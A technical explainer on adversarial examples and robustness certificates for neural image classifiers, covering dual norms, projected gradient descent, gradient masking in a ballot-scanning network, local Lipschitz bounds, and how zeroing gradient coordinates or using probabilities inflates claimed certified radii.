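# Gradient masking and the validity of gradient-norm robustness certificates for neural classifiers

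## What is a robustness certificate, and what does it mean for a gradient to be masked?

A neural image classifier uses an image's pixel values to compute a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, and predicts the class with the highest score. A small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can often alter that prediction, even when a person can't see the difference. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. A robustness certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given image, called the certified radius. One quick way to calculate a radius is to divide the winning class's lead by the size of the gradient, which measures how fast the lead changes as the pixels change. This works only if the gradient reflects how the classifier behaves near the image. Some networks have gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples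 lie close to the image but the gradient gives almost no indication of them.

### Margin, gradient and threat model

A small classifier from election research can illustrate the definitions. Many ballots in the United States have printed bubbles that voters fill in by hand, and a scanner has to decide whether each bubble is marked or blank. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained several networks to do this from greyscale images of 40 × 50 pixels. One of them is a ResNet-20, a convolutional network with about 568,000 parameters. Its input x is a list of 2,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is two logits, one for "mark" and one for "blank".

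The margin g(x) is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of its rival. For one image of a mark, the logits were 49.218 and −48.582, so the margin was 97.8. The prediction changes when the margin falls below zero. With more than two classes, there is a margin for every rival, and the attacker needs to push only one of them below zero. The input gradient ∇g(x) is a list of 2,000 numbers, one per pixel, each giving the rate at which the margin changes with that pixel. For a tiny perturbation δ, the new margin is roughly g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

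A distance is meaningful only under a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. In the ballot case, the attacker has corrupted the printing firm and wants a bubble that looks empty to the voter but that the scanner counts as a vote. The mathematical version is cruder and allows all perturbations whose size, in some norm, is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole list of changes. Mahmood and colleagues used ℓ∞ and judged that changes below 8/255, about eight grey levels, are not noticeable on a screen. If all 2,000 pixels change by 8/255, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is about 1.4, so a radius is close to useless unless its norm is stated.

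### The dual norm

Suppose an image has three pixels and the gradient of the margin is (2, −1, 2). An attacker who may move each pixel by 0.1 lowers the first and third and raises the second. The margin drops by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is 0.1 times 5, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries (its ℓ1 norm). An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.1 does best by moving directly against the gradient, which lowers the margin by 0.3, or 0.1 times the gradient's ℓ2 norm, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3.

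A perturbation of ℓp norm ε can change a linear function by at most ε times the ℓq norm of its gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm, so ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses the ℓ∞ case. It maximizes a linear approximation of the classifier's training loss by shifting every pixel by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry.

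If the three-pixel margin starts at 1 and is linear, it reaches zero at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/5 or an ℓ2 distance of 1/3. An easy mistake is to divide the margin by the gradient's ℓ2 norm when the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. Here that gives 0.33 instead of 0.2, and with 2,000 pixels it can overstate the distance by a factor of up to √2000, about 45.

Networks aren't linear, so the division gives a guaranteed bound only if its denominator is at least as large as the gradient norm everywhere in the region the attacker can reach. The denominator must therefore be at least the local Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the margin can change in that region.

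### Attacks, certificates and scores

Every image has a true distance to its nearest adversarial example. *CNN-Cert* (2018) notes that computing this distance exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (the common activation that replaces negative values with zero). In practice, people therefore compute bounds on it.

An attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. If somebody finds an adversarial example at distance 0.05, the true distance is at most 0.05, whatever the network's design. If the attack finds nothing, the true distance could still be anything. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance, and it covers all perturbations inside that radius, including those that no known attack would try. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender has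 to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack is enough to refute a defence.

The difference matters when new attacks appear. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports a network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, that misclassifies 4.2% of clean test images and has a certificate that no attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can push the error above 35%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, report more than 89% accuracy on MNIST against the strongest attacks they tried. Although the second result looks much better, a cleverer attack could lower it, while the 35% bound holds as long as the proof is correct.

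Other methods produce scores, which estimate the lower bound without proving it. The best known is CLEVER. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, first proved that the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, for the rival class that makes this ratio smallest, is a valid lower bound. They then estimated the constant by sampling gradients at random points near the image and extrapolating to the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of largest observations. The theorem gives a certificate when the constant is known, but the sampled estimate does not, because the samples may miss the steepest point. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Weng and colleagues had themselves called CLEVER an estimate, but *RDI* (2025), which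 proposes another robustness metric, still lists it among the methods that give provable lower bounds.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It climbs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The attacker starts at the image or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel a small fixed step α in the direction of its gradient entry's sign. If a pixel has left the allowed region, the attacker puts it back at the nearest permitted value. Then the same again, for tens or thousands of rounds:

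x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇L(x_t) )

where Π is the putting back, or projection. On the ballots Mahmood and colleagues took 20 steps of 0.00155 with ε = 0.031, just enough for a pixel to travel from its original value to the edge of the budget.

There is decent evidence that PGD works well when gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients of the loss would do much better. They conceded that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such methods rarely find. A masked network can have many of these points.

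### When the gradient stops being useful

PGD fails on the ballot network, although nobody had tried to defend it. The network turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. For the mark with logits 49.218 and −48.582, the probability of "blank" is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to hold at full precision, and it came out as exactly 0. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the computed probabilities minus the correct ones, here [1, 0] − [1, 0], so the gradient is zero at the logits and therefore at every pixel. A similar-looking mark with logits 18.516 and −18.059 gave a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ instead, which is enough for PGD to work because it uses only the sign of each gradient component.

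Mahmood and colleagues then repeated the attack, this time using the difference of the two logits as the loss. This is the margin with its sign reversed, computed without the softmax. The table gives the robust accuracy, the share of test bubbles still classified correctly under a PGD variant with automatic step sizes, for two versions of the ResNet-20. One was trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, while the other's training data also included borderline marks.

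| ℓ∞ budget | Clear bubbles only, cross-entropy | Clear bubbles only, logit difference | With borderline marks, cross-entropy | With borderline marks, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

The cross-entropy columns can't be measuring true robustness. At 255/255 the attacker can change every pixel to any value, so no classifier should stay accurate. True robust accuracy also can't rise from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows, because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows. Athalye and colleagues list both patterns among the symptoms of masking. The logit columns show that only the gradient of the loss had vanished, while the gradient of the margin was still usable. A certificate that divides logits by logit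 gradients would therefore avoid this particular failure, but one that divided the gap in probabilities, 1, by its computed gradient, 0, would give an infinite radius.

The term "gradient masking" dates from about 2016, when Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. They objected that such defences hide the model's sensitive directions without removing them. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks gradients around the training points. The fast gradient sign method failed when they ran it directly on the distilled network, but it succeeded when they trained an ordinary substitute network to imitate the distilled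 one and computed the perturbations on the substitute, whatever the distillation setting.

That definition covers only defences, so it is too narrow for the ballot network. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, describes masking as a condition of a network whose gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples that do exist. This description applies whether or not anyone intended the masking. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see masking in classifiers without a defence, but Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, had already found it as a side effect of training for privacy. Mahmood and colleagues were therefore first only if privacy training counts as a defence.

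Athalye and colleagues sorted the causes of gradient masking into three types. They called the masking "obfuscated gradients" when a defence's design guarantees it, and found this in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the network contains a step without a usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Rounding is the cleanest example, since a staircase is flat almost everywhere. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at very low precision to save memory.
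- Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or in its preprocessing. A gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the average behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, typically when a defence feeds its output back through a network many times over.

The boundaries between these categories are a bit arbitrary. The zeros in the ballot network count as "shattered" gradients in this scheme because numerical instability causes them, even though they look like vanishing gradients.

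Masked gradients can also be large. Gomes tested a network that had been trained against one-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It classified 71% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy rose to 88.5% under the one-step attack but fell to 0% under PGD. In networks like this, the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again, so the gradient at the image is large but doesn't point towards an effective attack. In the masked networks that Boenisch and colleagues built, most internal gradients were zero and some of the rest were extremely large. An attack that uses no gradients fooled one of these networks on 95.3% of images. With the same budget, it fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design on 19.1%.

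It is sometimes easy to show that a gradient is useless to an attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and restore an image before classifying it. Replacing the gradient of one of these defences with random noise left the results about the same, which suggests that the real gradient gave the attacker very little useful information.

### Masked models and dropped coordinates

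"Masking" has a second meaning in this field, and confusing the two causes problems. It can also mean setting some entries of a gradient to zero before computing its norm, perhaps to ignore pixels near the border of the bubble or to keep only the largest entries. However the entries are chosen, this changes only the calculation, whereas gradient masking is a property of the network, present whether or not anyone computes a norm.

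Both can make a gradient-norm bound too large by shrinking the norm in its denominator. In the earlier three-pixel example, the gradient is (2, −1, 2) and the margin is 1. Dropping the first coordinate lowers the ℓ1 norm from 5 to 3, which raises the claimed radius from 0.2 to 0.33. But an attacker can still change the prediction by moving all three pixels by 0.21, because dropping the coordinate doesn't stop the attacker from changing the first pixel. The larger radius would be correct only if the threat model forbade changing that pixel.

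Masking can make the claimed radius too large even when no coordinate of the gradient has been dropped. Goodfellow's example puts a rounding step with 255 levels in front of an ordinary vulnerable classifier. The predictions barely change and the adversarial examples remain, but the gradient is zero at almost every point, so dividing the margin by the gradient's norm gives an infinite radius. (Masking of the kind Gomes found, with large gradients, makes the claimed radius smaller, which makes it less useful but not in itself unsafe.) An evaluator can put back the gradient entry for a dropped coordinate, but there is no informative gradient to restore behind a rounding step. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, had to replace such steps with a differentiable stand-in before sampling. That helps an evaluator who knows the step is there, but the result is still an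 estimate.

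## When does the size of the gradient bound the distance to an adversarial example?

If the classifier is linear, the distance to the nearest adversarial example is exactly the margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient. For a neural network, the gradient can change from point to point, so the denominator must be at least as large as this norm everywhere in a region around the image. The quotient is then a lower bound on the distance, but the guarantee applies only within that region.

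### Linear classifiers

Take a linear margin g(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every input, and a perturbation δ changes the margin by exactly w·δ. The dual-norm limit on that change is known as Hölder's inequality:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p.

For an ℓ∞ attacker the proof takes one line. If no pixel moves by more than ε, each product w_i δ_i has size at most ε|w_i|, and adding these up gives ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. For ℓ2 it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In either case

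g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is less than g(x)/‖w‖_q.

This radius is exact because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks from the earlier three-pixel example achieve the worst case for any linear margin. An ℓ1 attack achieves it by changing only the pixel with the largest weight. A worst-case perturbation of length g(x)/‖w‖_q makes the two logits tie, so only strictly shorter perturbations are guaranteed to be safe.

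With several classes, the nearest decision boundary isn't always the one with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose that class scores 1 below the top class, and the difference between their weights has dual norm 2. The boundary between them is then at a distance of 0.5. If another class scores 3 below the top class but the difference in weights has dual norm 10, its boundary with the top class is only 0.3 away.

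The formula also assumes that pixel values can change freely, but real pixel values stay between 0 and 1. In the three-pixel example, with weights (2, −1, 2) and a margin of 1, the ℓ∞ radius was 0.2. If the first pixel is already 0, the attacker can't lower it, and the other two pixels have to change by 1/3 to bring the margin to zero. The radius of 0.2 is still a valid lower bound, but the exact distance is now 1/3. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives algorithms that find the exact distance for a linear classifier under these limits in not much more time than it takes to sort the pixels.

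### Zeros that really are in the weights

Some linear classifiers have gradients with many true zeros. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) studied classifiers that first compress an image with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. Ordinary PCA typically gives almost every pixel some weight in every sum, whereas sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero. On MNIST, each of their sparse sums used about 5% of the pixels, or roughly 39 of 784.

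Let W be the matrix of these weights, and let a linear head with weights u and bias b classify the compressed image. The margin is u·Wx + b and its gradient is Wᵀu, so the certified radius is the margin divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for an ℓ∞ attacker or by ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for an ℓ2 attacker. If a pixel has zero weight in every sum, changing it does not affect the prediction. Its gradient entry is correctly zero at every input, unlike the zero an evaluator substitutes for a dropped coordinate, so any resulting increase in the radius is real.

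The benefit of using fewer pixels depends on the norm used to measure distance. If the weights of a single sum have Euclidean length 1, their ℓ1 norm is 28 when they are spread evenly over 784 pixels and about 6.2 when they are spread evenly over 39. With the same margin, the ℓ∞ radius is therefore about 4.5 times larger with 39 pixels. The ℓ2 radius doesn't change, because the ℓ2 norm of the weights is 1 in both cases.

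Steunou and colleagues claim more generally that sparsity shrinks both norms, but their proof doesn't quite support this. They show that ‖Wᵀu‖₁ is at most ‖u‖₂ times the sum of the lengths of W's columns, and that ‖Wᵀu‖₂ is at most ‖u‖₂ times the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. They then argue that zeros in W reduce these upper bounds, but reducing an upper bound on a norm doesn't prove that the norm itself shrinks. Sparsity also can't reduce the stretching factor in the ℓ2 bound. As they define the two methods, the rows of W in ordinary PCA are perpendicular and have length 1, so the factor is exactly 1. In sparse PCA the rows have length 1 but needn't be perpendicular, so the factor is 1 or more. It is easy to check whether a particular sparse classifier has a larger radius, since computing Wᵀu takes one matrix multiplication. The margin needs checking too because, as Steunou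 and colleagues acknowledge, sparsity alone doesn't keep it large.

They also considered non-linear heads. If the head has Lipschitz constant L_C, its outputs change by at most L_C times the change in the compressed image. A smaller norm for W therefore tightens the overall bound if L_C stays the same, but they trained a separate head for each kind of PCA, so there's no reason to expect L_C to stay the same. They attacked classifiers whose heads had two hidden layers, but didn't certify them. Under a one-step attack of ℓ∞ size 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. Sparse PCA also did better against 40 steps of PGD. Its lead was smaller against Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's outputs. This is reasonable evidence that the sparse versions are harder to attack, but it doesn't give a radius within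 which any of the non-linear classifiers is safe.

### The general theorem

In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, so the proof has to follow it from the image x to the perturbed image x + δ. Move between them in a straight line. After a fraction t of the journey, the margin is changing at the rate ∇g(x + tδ)·δ, and adding up these changes gives

g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

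Now let L(R) be the largest ℓq norm of ∇g anywhere in the ℓp ball of radius R around x. If ‖δ‖_p is at most R, the whole line lies inside the ball. Hölder's inequality then applies at every point of the line, so the integral can't be lower than −L(R)·‖δ‖_p, and

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L(R)·‖δ‖_p.

The margin stays positive if δ fits inside the ball and is also shorter than g(x)/L(R). This holds for every R, so the certified radius is the best value that any R gives:

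r = max over R > 0 of min( R, g(x)/L(R) ).

The minimum includes R itself because L(R) limits the slope only inside the ball. If the division gives a number larger than R, the proof covers only distances up to R. A larger ball allows longer perturbations but may contain steeper slopes.

Suppose the margin is g(x) = 1 − x − x², with a single input at x = 0. The steepest slope between −R and R is 1 + 2R, and we divide the margin at 0, which is 1, by this slope. With R = 0.2, the division gives 0.71, but this certifies only a radius of 0.2 because the slope bound doesn't hold beyond R. With R = 1, it gives 0.33. The best choice is R = 0.5, where the division also gives 0.5. The margin reaches zero at x = 0.618, so a radius of 0.5 is valid and fairly close to the true distance. Using only the slope at x = 0 would give a radius of 1, but the margin at x = 1 is −1.

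### Several classes, and why the ball matters

Hein and Andriushchenko proved this theorem for classifiers with any number of classes. If the classifier predicts class c with logits f₁, …, f_K, then

r = max over R > 0 of min( R, min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x))/L_j(R) ),

where L_j(R) is the largest ℓq norm of ∇f_c − ∇f_j in the ball. They presented it as the first formal robustness guarantee tailored to the individual input.

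Taking the gradient of the difference between two logits, instead of bounding each logit's slope separately, can give a much larger radius. Suppose f_c = 100x + 1 and f_j = 99x. Their difference is x + 1, which reaches zero at a distance of 1 from x = 0. Adding the two slopes gives 199 and a radius of about 0.005. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), states a version that uses a single Lipschitz constant for the whole list of logits. It divides the margin by that constant times 2 for ℓ∞ or √2 for ℓ2. This version is sound and often more convenient, but it misses the cancellation between the slopes, so it also gives about 0.005 here.

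Before 2017, researchers had mostly considered global Lipschitz constants. In 2013, for instance, Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers to get one number for all inputs. Hein and Andriushchenko objected that an ideal classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes. The steep parts determine the global constant, even for an image far from them. They compared local and global guarantees on MNIST and CIFAR-10 using networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The local guarantee was larger with every dataset and training method. The global guarantee averaged 69% of the local one's size at best and 13% at worst. Hein and Andriushchenko had no comparable way to bound the gradient of a deep network, and they called tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

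Some networks have no global constant. Luo and colleagues explain that standard dot-product attention, the operation at the centre of transformer models, has none because its slope has no upper limit over all possible inputs. Inputs in a ball of fixed size are bounded, so a finite L(R) is still possible.

### A zero gradient close to an adversarial example

The gradient at the image itself can be completely uninformative even in a tiny network. Consider the margin

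m(x) = 0.5 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1)

at x = 0. It contains one ReLU unit, which is switched off at this input. The gradient is 0, so dividing the margin by it gives an infinite radius. But the unit switches on at x = 0.1, and after that the margin falls steeply and reaches zero at x = 0.15.

The general theorem gives a valid bound here. For any R up to 0.1, the slope is zero throughout the ball, so the certified radius is R. For any larger R, the steepest slope is 10 and the division gives only 0.05. The largest certified radius is therefore 0.1, two thirds of the true distance.

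The missing third comes from the step in the proof that replaces an integral with a maximum. This treats the steepest slope in the ball as if it applied all the way from the image. With a bound L(s) for every smaller ball, the same argument gives more: the prediction can't change before the distance r at which

∫₀^r L(s) ds = g(x).

It gives exactly 0.15 in this example and exactly 0.618 in the earlier quadratic example. However, it requires bounding the gradient over many balls, and bounding it over one is already difficult. Sampling nearby gradients would take less computation but could miss the steep part. A limit on curvature would have to rule out such a sudden bend.

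*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* notes that defences which shrink the gradient only at the training images tend to produce this kind of bend, leaving sharp curvature close to those images. Its certificate therefore uses the largest gradient norm over the entire ℓ∞ ball.

### Jumps and kinks

The integral formula fails if the margin can jump. Suppose the margin is 1 when x < 0.05 and −1 when x ≥ 0.05. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so carelessly applying the theorem at x = 0 gives L(R) = 0 and certifies every distance, although the prediction changes at x = 0.05. Goodfellow's rounding step causes the same failure, even if the evaluator checks the gradient everywhere it exists.

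*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* states that its argument holds for any margin that is differentiable almost everywhere. That condition is too weak, because the step function satisfies it. The error does not affect the ReLU and sigmoid networks in that work, which have no jumps. The argument does hold if the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant in the ball. Continuity alone is not enough. The Cantor function, for example, rises continuously from 0 to 1, yet its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Networks made of linear layers, convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling meet the Lipschitz condition.

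ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and the gradient doesn't exist. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires continuous derivatives, and their experiments used a smooth approximation to the ReLU, but the result easily extends to real ReLUs. A straight line from x to x + δ usually crosses kinks at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. The line could instead run along a kink for its whole length, but shifting it sideways by a tiny amount avoids this. Since the margin is continuous, a bound that holds for arbitrarily small shifts also holds for the original line.

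Weng and colleagues reached the same conclusion using one-sided directional derivatives, which exist even at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved a more general version for any Lipschitz function. At a kink, they replace the missing gradient with a set containing all the limits of nearby gradients and all the weighted averages of those limits. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of any element of these sets over the region. A weighted average can't have a larger norm than the largest norm among the limits being averaged, so the kinks don't increase the constant. *LipBaB* (2021), an algorithm for computing exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks, relies on this fact to ignore the points where the gradient doesn't exist.

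Software can still return a wrong number at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of writing the function x as

2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The function f(x) = x has slope 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation can compute the wrong slope at x = 0 when the function is written with ReLUs. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. For one way of writing f, this gives a slope of 2 at x = 0, which only makes the claimed radius too small. But if f is written as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the same convention gives a slope of 0 and an infinite claimed radius. Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for all ReLU networks except a set of weights with zero volume, automatic differentiation returns a valid generalized gradient at every input. Even with a correct gradient at a kink, the certificate still needs the maximum gradient norm over the ball.

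### Logits or probabilities

A binary classifier can report a logit z or the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). It predicts the positive class when z > 0, or equivalently when p > 1/2. The choice of output doesn't affect any prediction, so the adversarial examples are the same either way. But it can greatly change the radius calculated by dividing the margin by the gradient norm at one point.

On the probability scale, the margin is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. By the chain rule its gradient is 2p(1 − p)∇z. The claimed radius is therefore

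(2p − 1) / (2p(1 − p)·‖∇z‖) = sinh(z)/‖∇z‖,

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and ‖·‖ is the dual norm. The same calculation on the logit gives z/‖∇z‖. For small z the two nearly agree, but the hyperbolic sine grows exponentially.

| Logit z | Claimed radius from the logit | Claimed radius from the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/‖∇z‖ | 1.2/‖∇z‖ |
| 5 | 5/‖∇z‖ | 74/‖∇z‖ |
| 10 | 10/‖∇z‖ | 11,000/‖∇z‖ |
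| 20 | 20/‖∇z‖ | 2.4 × 10⁸/‖∇z‖ |

Suppose that z is linear with weights of ℓ1 norm 100, and that z = 20 at some image. The exact ℓ∞ distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values, is 0.2. Computing the radius from the probability p instead gives 2.4 million, even though pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The radius is this large because the sigmoid shrinks the gradient without making the classifier more robust. In 32-bit arithmetic p rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient can be zero, as it was for the ballot network.

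The general theorem remains sound on the probability scale because the ball includes the steeper part of the sigmoid nearer the boundary. For the linear classifier with z = 20, optimising over R gives about 16.6/‖∇z‖, somewhat below the true 20/‖∇z‖. Using the sigmoid's global Lipschitz constant, 1/4, is also safe but gives a radius of only 2/‖∇z‖. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work had listed this constant as 1, which would cut the radius by another factor of four. They also correct the softmax constant from 1 to 1/2.

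Using probabilities can also cause problems for methods that don't use gradients. In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2023) rate a classifier on images from a generative model. For each image, they subtract the probability of the most probable other class from that of the correct class, set the result to zero if the classifier is wrong, and multiply it by √(π/2), about 1.25. They state a theorem that the average of these scores is a certified lower bound on the mean ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example, for any classifier whose outputs lie between 0 and 1.

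The score can't be a valid bound as stated, because it depends on the softmax temperature, an adjustable number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. Lowering the temperature pushes the gap between the top two probabilities towards 1 on every correctly classified image without changing any prediction. If a classifier gets all the generated images right, its score then approaches 1.25, even if the true distances average 0.1. Li and colleagues treat the output layer and its temperature as design choices, which they can calibrate using the sizes of known successful attacks. They report that their scores rank models in much the same order as a standard attack benchmark. A score tuned this way may well be useful for comparing models, but it doesn't certify a distance for any of them.

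## Does the bound survive when some gradient coordinates are set to zero?

Setting gradient coordinates to zero enlarges the claimed radius, as in the earlier three-pixel example. The larger radius is correct if the attacker can't change the corresponding input coordinates or the classifier ignores them. Otherwise it is usually too large, and correcting it requires a proven limit on how much those input coordinates can change the margin.

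### What the masked norm leaves out

Take a linear margin g(x) = w·x + b and divide the inputs into a kept set K and a dropped set D. The effect of a perturbation δ divides in the same way:

w·δ = w_K·δ_K + w_D·δ_D.

The masked norm ‖w_K‖_q limits the kept term but puts no limit on the dropped one. An ℓ∞ attacker can make both terms as bad as possible at once, because moving one pixel by ε doesn't use up the budget for any other pixel. The margin can therefore fall by

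ε‖w_K‖₁ + ε‖w_D‖₁ = ε‖w‖₁.

The true radius is g(x)/‖w‖₁, but the evaluator claims g(x)/‖w_K‖₁. The claimed radius is too large by the factor

‖w‖₁/‖w_K‖₁ = 1 + ‖w_D‖₁/‖w_K‖₁.

Suppose w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), b = −0.5 and all three inputs are 1, so the margin is 0.5. The ℓ1 norm of w is 1 and the true ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, since lowering every input to 0.5 produces a tie. If the evaluator drops the first coordinate, the norm falls to 0.4 and the claimed radius rises to 1.25. But lowering the first input alone by just over 0.833 changes the prediction.

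A wrong radius doesn't always have such a simple counterexample. If the evaluator drops the third coordinate instead, the claimed radius is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Changing the third input alone would have to move it by 5 to change the prediction, which is impossible for a pixel between 0 and 1. The claim is still false, because lowering all three inputs by 0.51 changes the prediction. For a linear margin, moving only the dropped coordinates can refute the claimed radius only if ‖w_D‖₁ exceeds ‖w_K‖₁.

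Real image classifiers can fail when very few coordinates change. *DeepDefense* (2025) finds that networks trained with a gradient-based penalty are about as vulnerable as the other networks it tests to OnePixel, an attack that changes a single pixel and doesn't use gradients.

An attacker doesn't need the evaluator's gradient to exploit a dropped coordinate. SignHunter, the attack in Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), uses the fact that the first-order change in the loss is a sum with one term per coordinate, so the best direction for each coordinate doesn't depend on the others. It starts with a random direction, up or down, for every coordinate. It then reverses all of them, then each half, then each quarter and so on, undoing any reversal that lowers the loss. For an image with 3,072 coordinates, it needs at most 8,192 queries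 to do at least as well as the fast gradient sign method, provided that small differences in the loss approximate its slope well.

### Many small entries

Setting only the small gradient entries to zero can still greatly inflate the certified radius. Suppose a linear classifier takes CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 inputs. Its margin is 0.05, and 100 of its weights have size 0.002 while the other 2,972 have size 0.0005. The sizes of the large weights add up to 0.2 and those of the small ones to 1.486, so dropping the small ones inflates the ℓ∞ radius by a factor of 1.686/0.2, or about 8.4. The claimed radius is 0.25, or about 64 grey levels out of 255, while the true radius is under 8 grey levels.

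The error is smaller for an ℓ2 attacker, who has to share one budget among all the inputs. The squared norms add up, so the factor is

√(1 + ‖w_D‖₂²/‖w_K‖₂²),

which is about 1.7 here. For an ℓ1 attacker there is no error at all. The dual norm is then the size of the largest weight, which is 0.002 with or without the small ones.

If an evaluator keeps the k largest of n gradient entries by magnitude, the average kept magnitude is at least as large as the overall average. Zeroing the rest therefore inflates the bound by a factor of at most n/k under ℓ∞ and √(n/k) under ℓ2, or about 31 and 5.5 when k = 100 and n = 3,072. The worst case occurs when all entries have the same magnitude, and real networks may be fairly close to it, since Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly found that the magnitudes of the loss gradient's entries were concentrated around similar values.

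They also found that, on 1,000 random images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), a one-step attack caused about 70% misclassification when it had the correct signs for only the largest 30% of gradient entries. This success rate is weak evidence for dropping the small entries, because an attack with budget to spare can succeed while using it inefficiently. If all the entries have the same size, an attacker who moves only 30% of the pixels needs 3.3 times the budget of one who moves them all. A certificate has to account for all of that difference, even though the success rate may barely reflect it.

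### Coordinates the attacker cannot change

If the threat model forbids changing the coordinates in D, then δ_D = 0 and the dropped term is zero. The masked radius is then correct for a linear margin. For a network, the general theorem holds with the largest masked norm over the perturbations the attacker can make.

Malware detection has natural masks of this kind. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, used a dataset that describes each Windows program with 2,381 features. The attacks they considered pad a program with extra bytes without changing what it does. This affects only the three groups of features that describe byte frequencies, byte entropy and the sections of the file. A network trained against perturbations of these groups alone detected more of the modified malware than one trained against perturbations of about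 the same average size to all features.

They describe the threat model with a weighted norm, ‖Ωδ‖_p ≤ ε, where Ω is a matrix of weights. If Ω is diagonal, the matching dual norm divides each gradient entry by its weight before taking the usual ℓq norm. Increasing a feature's weight lets the attacker change it less and makes its gradient entry count for less. Setting the entry to zero is the limit as the weight goes to infinity. Their malware mask puts zeros in Ω for the features that can't change. Taken literally, a zero weight would let the attacker change those features without limit, but their description of the training makes clear that they meant the opposite.

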